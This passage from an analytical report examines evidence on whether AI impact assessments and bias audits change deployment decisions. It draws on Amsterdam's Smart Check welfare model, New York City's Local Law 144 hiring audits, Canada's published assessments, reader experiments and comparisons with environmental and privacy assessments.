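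There isn't enough evidence to credit the impact assessments with those changes. Every high-impact use faced the same deadline, so there is no comparison group, and the agencies reported on themselves. A system could also fail because it had no appeal process or trained staff, even if its impact assessment was excellent. Cost, staff cuts or an expiring contract could have ended some of these projects anyway.

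OMB could have learned more by staggering the deadline. If it had randomly assigned half of the high-impact uses to comply by April and the rest by October, it could have compared the two groups that summer to measure the combined effect of the seven practices. To isolate the effect of the impact assessment, OMB would have had to let some agencies postpone only that practice. Deliberately delaying a safeguard is hard to justify when a system affects people's rights. Several agencies did delay theirs, but nobody learned anything from those delays. A simpler improvement would be to add two fields to the inventory, one for what the agency changed and one for which practice led to the change.

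## Evidence from cities, Canada, experiments and older kinds of assessment

Amsterdam's record of its welfare fraud model contains much of what the US federal inventories leave out, including what the city tested, who objected, what it changed and why it stopped. New York City's law on hiring software provides a different kind of evidence because it requires private employers to test their tools every year.

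### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Every welfare application in Amsterdam goes first to a caseworker, who passes suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' screening. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Smart Check scored each application using 15 facts about the applicant, such as assets and past benefits, and sent every application above 0.56 to the investigators.

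After a public records request, Amsterdam gave its code and documents to the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and ran tests on applicants' data for the newsroom. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the statistics. MIT Technology Review's companion article, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), follows the people involved.

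The city did most of what a good impact assessment requires. It tested for bias, did a human rights assessment and left nationality, sex and age out of the model. It consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved.

The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, first saw the plan in autumn 2021. Its feedback led the city to use fewer facts about applicants and to drop age. In March 2022 the council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that scoring everyone was disproportionate. It asked the city to abandon the model, but the city continued.

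In May 2022 the city ran the model on recent applications. Experts investigated the flagged ones again, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.53 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.29 |
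| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.70 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | 0.84 |

The city judged fairness by the second measure because it wanted every group to bear the same burden of needless investigations. Among people whose applications needed no investigation, the false positive rate was 1.70 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch ones. The gap looks smaller on the city's measure because it divides by everyone in the group, including people who did need investigating, and in these figures they make up a larger share of the non-Dutch applicants. The two measures would be much closer where few applications need investigating.

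The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't fix the bias, so they changed how much weight each past case had in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants with real errors and more to those without errors, and did the opposite for Western applicants. This nearly removed the gap by nationality on the city's measure, but it widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined.

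In internal tests, the new version was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot ended, the city described the model in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register as fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing applications to investigate.

The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports dates this pilot to June to August 2023. This time a wrong flag could lead to a real investigation, and the bias reversed:

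| Stage | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch applicants | Men |
| Reweighted model, tested on past applications | Little difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch applicants | Women |

The model's main purpose was to send fewer people to investigators, but it also failed at this. It sent more, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing them. Lighthouse Reports suggests the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cut-off would have reduced flags, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain.

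Some of that reversal could have been chance. In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. If the 1,600 applications came equally from men and women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, the 95% interval for the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would run from about 0.93 to 1.62, which includes 1, or no difference. The city could still reasonably stop, since the model was not reducing investigations either and the city would have had to keep testing it on real applicants.

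The two accounts also differ on how the city compared the model with its staff. The Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the comparison with caseworkers depends on earlier data, and a change in who applied could explain part of the result.

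### What made Amsterdam stop

Every expert review approved Smart Check. The 2022 bias test led to a redesign, and the Participation Council got some inputs removed. But the city rejected the council's request to end the project, and nearly 1,600 people went through the pilot before it stopped.

The pilot results prompted the final decision. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, admitted that the city could not say for certain that the model didn't discriminate. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. Groot Wassink later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

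The pilot supplied the evidence, and the criticism Groot Wassink expected gave him a reason to act on it. The objectors may have mattered more here than in 2022, because they had already made welfare profiling a political risk. We cannot know whether he would have granted the extra year without them. But he was outside the project team and had to defend the result in public.

Amsterdam is one city, and an unusually open one. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. The journalists also relied on Amsterdam to run their tests, and the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results. Still, the Amsterdam case is stronger evidence than the federal withdrawals, because the test results came before the decision and the official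 who made it cited them.

The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on Deloitte. One council member thought the money could have paid for more staff to talk to residents in person. Hans de Zwart, a critic who had advised the city informally, argued that it had used every tool of responsible AI on something it should never have attempted. He asked why the city didn't build a model to find people who were missing out on benefits. The city could have considered that alternative in 2019, before it spent anything.

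### New York City's yearly bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares either selection rates or the share of people who score above the median, by sex and race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups, so an employer can post results showing that one group's rate is half the highest group's and keep using the tool.

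*Null Compliance* (2024) measured how many employers had posted anything. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
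| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Nobody can work out the compliance rate from these figures, because they don't show how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers. The 18 posted audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 employers used such a tool, but only 9% if 200 did. The 95% of employers without a posted audit therefore did not necessarily break the law. They may have no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover their tool, or may have done the audit and hidden it. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

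The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops, warehouses or hospitals. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notices that employers sent only to applicants.

### How employers decide whether the law covers them

The city's rules cover a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. That means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that based 40% of its decision on a software score, 30% on an interview and 30% on experience would need an audit, but it would not need one if it gave the three factors equal weight.

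Outsiders can't see these weights, and the employer may never have written them down. Recruiters can also give a score much more weight than the policy allows, especially if they are busy. NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says an earlier version of the rule would have covered most automated hiring tools. It also quotes Ben Fichter, whose firm has audited tools for dozens of vendors. He found that many employers said the law didn't cover them because their tool didn't entirely replace human decisions, although the rules don't require a tool to do so to be covered.

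Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. US federal agencies can similarly decide that a system isn't the "principal basis" for a decision. But an agency must still list the system in a public inventory, unless an exception applies, whereas a New York employer that decides it is exempt doesn't have to tell anyone.

Employers with the worst results have the most reason to decide that they are exempt, because a posted audit can become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. A lawsuit may cost far more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors mentioned clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then refused to post it. *Null Compliance* also found an employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer didn't answer the researchers,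 so it may have stopped using the tool or only stopped publishing the result.

### What the posted audits contain

Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits in *Null Compliance* were below 0.8. For a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024, and 53% of these had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. The 13 different reports in *Null Compliance* contained about 30 ratios each, so the nine low ratios could be spread over most of the reports.

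Gerchick and colleagues also checked whether employers repeated the audit, which has a fixed yearly deadline backed by fines. They found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports they had from 2023. Some of the other 12 employers may have stopped using their tools, in which case the law no longer required an audit. Others may have missed the deadline or moved the report somewhere the researchers didn't look.

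Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's reports. Employers and auditors often posted the new report at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier report and made the two harder to compare.

Some audits used data that had little to do with hiring. Employers can use test data when they don't have enough real applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will make almost any tool look fair, because they will tend to be similar across groups whatever the tool does. An employer can also rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, even if its own cut-off is much stricter than theirs.

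In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. If all of those applicants had belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, though Gerchick and colleagues accept that this is an extreme assumption. If those applicants were distributed across groups like the applicants whose race and sex were known, 28% of the ratios would be below 0.8.

### How the city enforced the law

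The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded in December 2025 that it was "ineffective". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One test caller was told to complain to the employer.

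The department had also checked 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. The comparison shows how well the department reviewed published audits, but it doesn't cover employers that published none.

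The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is a weak defence, because most test complaints didn't reach it and it didn't look for violations itself. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It refused to study why it got so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells these bias audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.

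The city may be stricter now. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026) describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities. The Comptroller's findings cover the law's first two years and could soon be out of date.

The clearest change in deployment came from one of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers. It used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York City jobs because of the law. That may have protected applicants from a biased tool or returned them to recruiters whose bias nobody measures. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law is reducing or increasing discrimination.

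MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026) notes that no other jurisdiction has copied New York City's law, and that the AI hiring laws Colorado and Connecticut passed in 2026 require notices but no bias audits. Poor compliance is evidence against New York's version of the audit, but weaker evidence against audits in general, because the city let employers decide who was covered and then hardly checked.

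### Canada's published assessments

Canadian federal departments have less freedom to keep their results private. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that 2023 amendments required them to publish both the algorithmic impact assessment and the findings of any peer review before launching a system.

Simply comparing the number of published assessments with the number of systems in the government's public AI register would give a misleading measure of compliance, because the register can include tools that play no part in decisions about people and so don't need an assessment. A fair count would first have to establish what each system does. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) examines the register critically, looking at how staff judgement, office procedures and software combine. It also points out that the effect of impact assessments depends on an institution's incentives and on how it carries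 out the assessments.

A published assessment records how a department described its system at one point in time, but not what the department would have built without the questionnaire. For example, the employment insurance model was rated Level I, the lowest level. The published answers don't show whether the questionnaire led the team to drop a riskier version or whether the team would have built the same model anyway.

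Canada could get better evidence with little extra work if departments published dated copies of both the early and final versions of the questionnaire. A researcher could then list every answer that changed and ask the team why, to learn which departments changed a design and which only reworded an answer.

### Experiments with people who read and write assessments

The Impact Assessment Card study is a better experiment than anything from Amsterdam, New York or Canada, but it measures something much narrower. It found that people wrote better emails for or against an AI system from a short card than from a full report. Bogucka and colleagues recruited 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Each participant read a one-page card about one invented supermarket system and a full report about another, in random order. One system identified shoppers by their faces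 at the checkout, and the other read licence plates in the car park.

Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had read. A high score required a clear recommendation and specific arguments on topics such as data, risks and safeguards. Because the order was random and the scoring was blind, the researchers' bias toward their own card is unlikely to explain its better scores.

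But an email recommending a bad system could get full marks if it was well argued. The participants also had no budget, launch date or manager who wanted a particular answer. *Null Compliance* adds the practical problem that people have to find a document before it can help them. Students who failed to find an audit had clicked through an average of 19 pages, and only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits were audits.

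Shorter documents may also reduce people's trust in the AI they describe. Bogucka and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people understood a short card about an AI model better than a long one, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading it. That could be a good result if the system deserved less trust.

There is less evidence about the people who write the documents. Bogucka and colleagues cite a study of model cards, the standard descriptions that developers publish with their models. It found that developers mostly filled in training details and neglected evaluations and environmental effects. They wrote most about what they already knew, and an impact assessment team might do the same if nobody asks it for evidence about applicants. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) studied the assessments in a classroom, with students who would not face the consequences of launching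 or delaying a system.

A more useful experiment would test officials who approve AI systems. Researchers could give them realistic files, some with a serious flaw such as a failed fairness test, and randomly vary whether the flaw appears on the first page or on page 60. Comparing how often officials approved the flawed systems in each case would show whether a clearer document changes decisions. The files would be invented, so no applicants would be at risk.

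### Environmental and privacy assessments

The US law on environmental impact statements requires agencies to study the effects of major projects before deciding on them. Like Local Law 144, it doesn't require anyone to choose the less harmful option. But opponents can sue an agency over a poor study, and a judge can send the study back and delay the project. The people affected can't sue under the federal AI memo or Local Law 144. The threat of a lawsuit over an environmental study may be weaker since 2025, when the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies in reviewing these studies.

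An agency that fears losing a lawsuit may move a road away from a wetland, or it may leave the road where it was and add 300 pages to the study. The number of lawsuits or pages doesn't show which it did. A count of changed projects would also miss any road that the agency moved before the formal study began, just as the federal AI inventories miss projects that agencies drop early.

Pollution monitoring offers more direct evidence about outside reviewers. *Null Compliance* cites studies in which companies and the outside auditors they hired reported false data on air quality. One was a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them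 from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories they audited polluted less.

New York's employers choose and pay their own auditors, as the Gujarat factories did, so the same reform might make bias audits more reliable. It might not make hiring fairer, because an employer whose audit accurately reports an impact ratio of 0.6 does not violate Local Law 144 by having that ratio. The factories had a legal limit to meet, and the regulator could act against them if an accurate reading exceeded it.

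Another study that *Null Compliance* cites found bias in official air quality measurements when local politicians could choose where to put the monitors. A team that chooses its own test data could bias its results in the same way. For example, the welfare office could leave out the district with the most seasonal workers and still report only accurate figures.

Privacy assessments can also involve an outside authority. In the EU, an organisation must consult the regulator before it starts if its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) shows a high risk it can't reduce. But a team that rates the remaining risk as "medium" avoids that step, so the safeguard depends on the team's own rating. Privacy approval also may not be evidence that a model is fair or accurate. Amsterdam's data protection officer and Personal Data Commission approved a model that later failed on both, though they may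 have been right about privacy.

Experience with environmental impact assessments applies only partly to AI. A dam stays where it is, its neighbours can see it, and removing it is very expensive, so most of the assessment has to happen before construction. A scoring model can change every month, and the people it harms may never learn that it exists or meet each other, which makes it harder for them to sue. But an office can usually switch a model off in a day. Repeated testing is therefore more useful for a model than for a dam, provided someone is willing to switch the model off.

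Outsiders can also measure pollution more easily than an AI system's errors. A campaign group can put its own air monitor outside a factory's fence, but to calculate a false positive rate it would need the welfare office's records, which privacy law may prevent the office from sharing. Amsterdam partly solved this problem by running the journalists' tests itself and giving them totals for each group.

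### Where the evidence agrees and where it clashes

The cases in Amsterdam, New York and Gujarat suggest that somebody outside the project has to be able to act on a bad result. In Amsterdam, Groot Wassink could overrule a team that wanted another year. The Gujarat regulator had a limit to enforce. New York's department could fine employers but seldom looked for violations, and half of the yearly reports were not visibly followed by another.

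The cases also show that results from real use are better evidence than formal approval. Three expert reviews and a successful test on old applications did not predict how Smart Check would perform in summer 2023. New York's random test scores are an extreme example of the same problem.

Publication had different effects in Amsterdam and New York. It helped in Amsterdam, where outsiders could check the model and a politician had to answer for it. In New York, the duty to publish seems to have encouraged some employers to hide their audits or decide that they were exempt. This is probably because Amsterdam risked embarrassment, while a private employer risks giving evidence to the people suing it, and only the employer could avoid the duty by reinterpreting its own hiring process. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to the enforcing agency, which would publish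 them all in one place. That would stop employers from quietly replacing old results, but it wouldn't reveal those that submit nothing unless the law also made every user of a hiring tool register it, regardless of how much weight they give its score.

The card study assumes that clearer information leads to better decisions, and Amsterdam is a partial counterexample. De Koning and the Participation Council both knew a good deal about Smart Check, but he wanted another year of testing, while the council had wanted to stop before the pilot. A better summary would not have settled their disagreement, which was about whether the city should score welfare applicants at all.

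Stopping a project also doesn't always lead to a better outcome for the people affected. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, who, according to the city's own analysis, wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants more often. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the choice "a bit like no decision". An applicant investigated for no reason in 2024 would have had much the same experience whether a caseworker or the model had flagged her, but the city had ended the pilot in which it would have counted her case.
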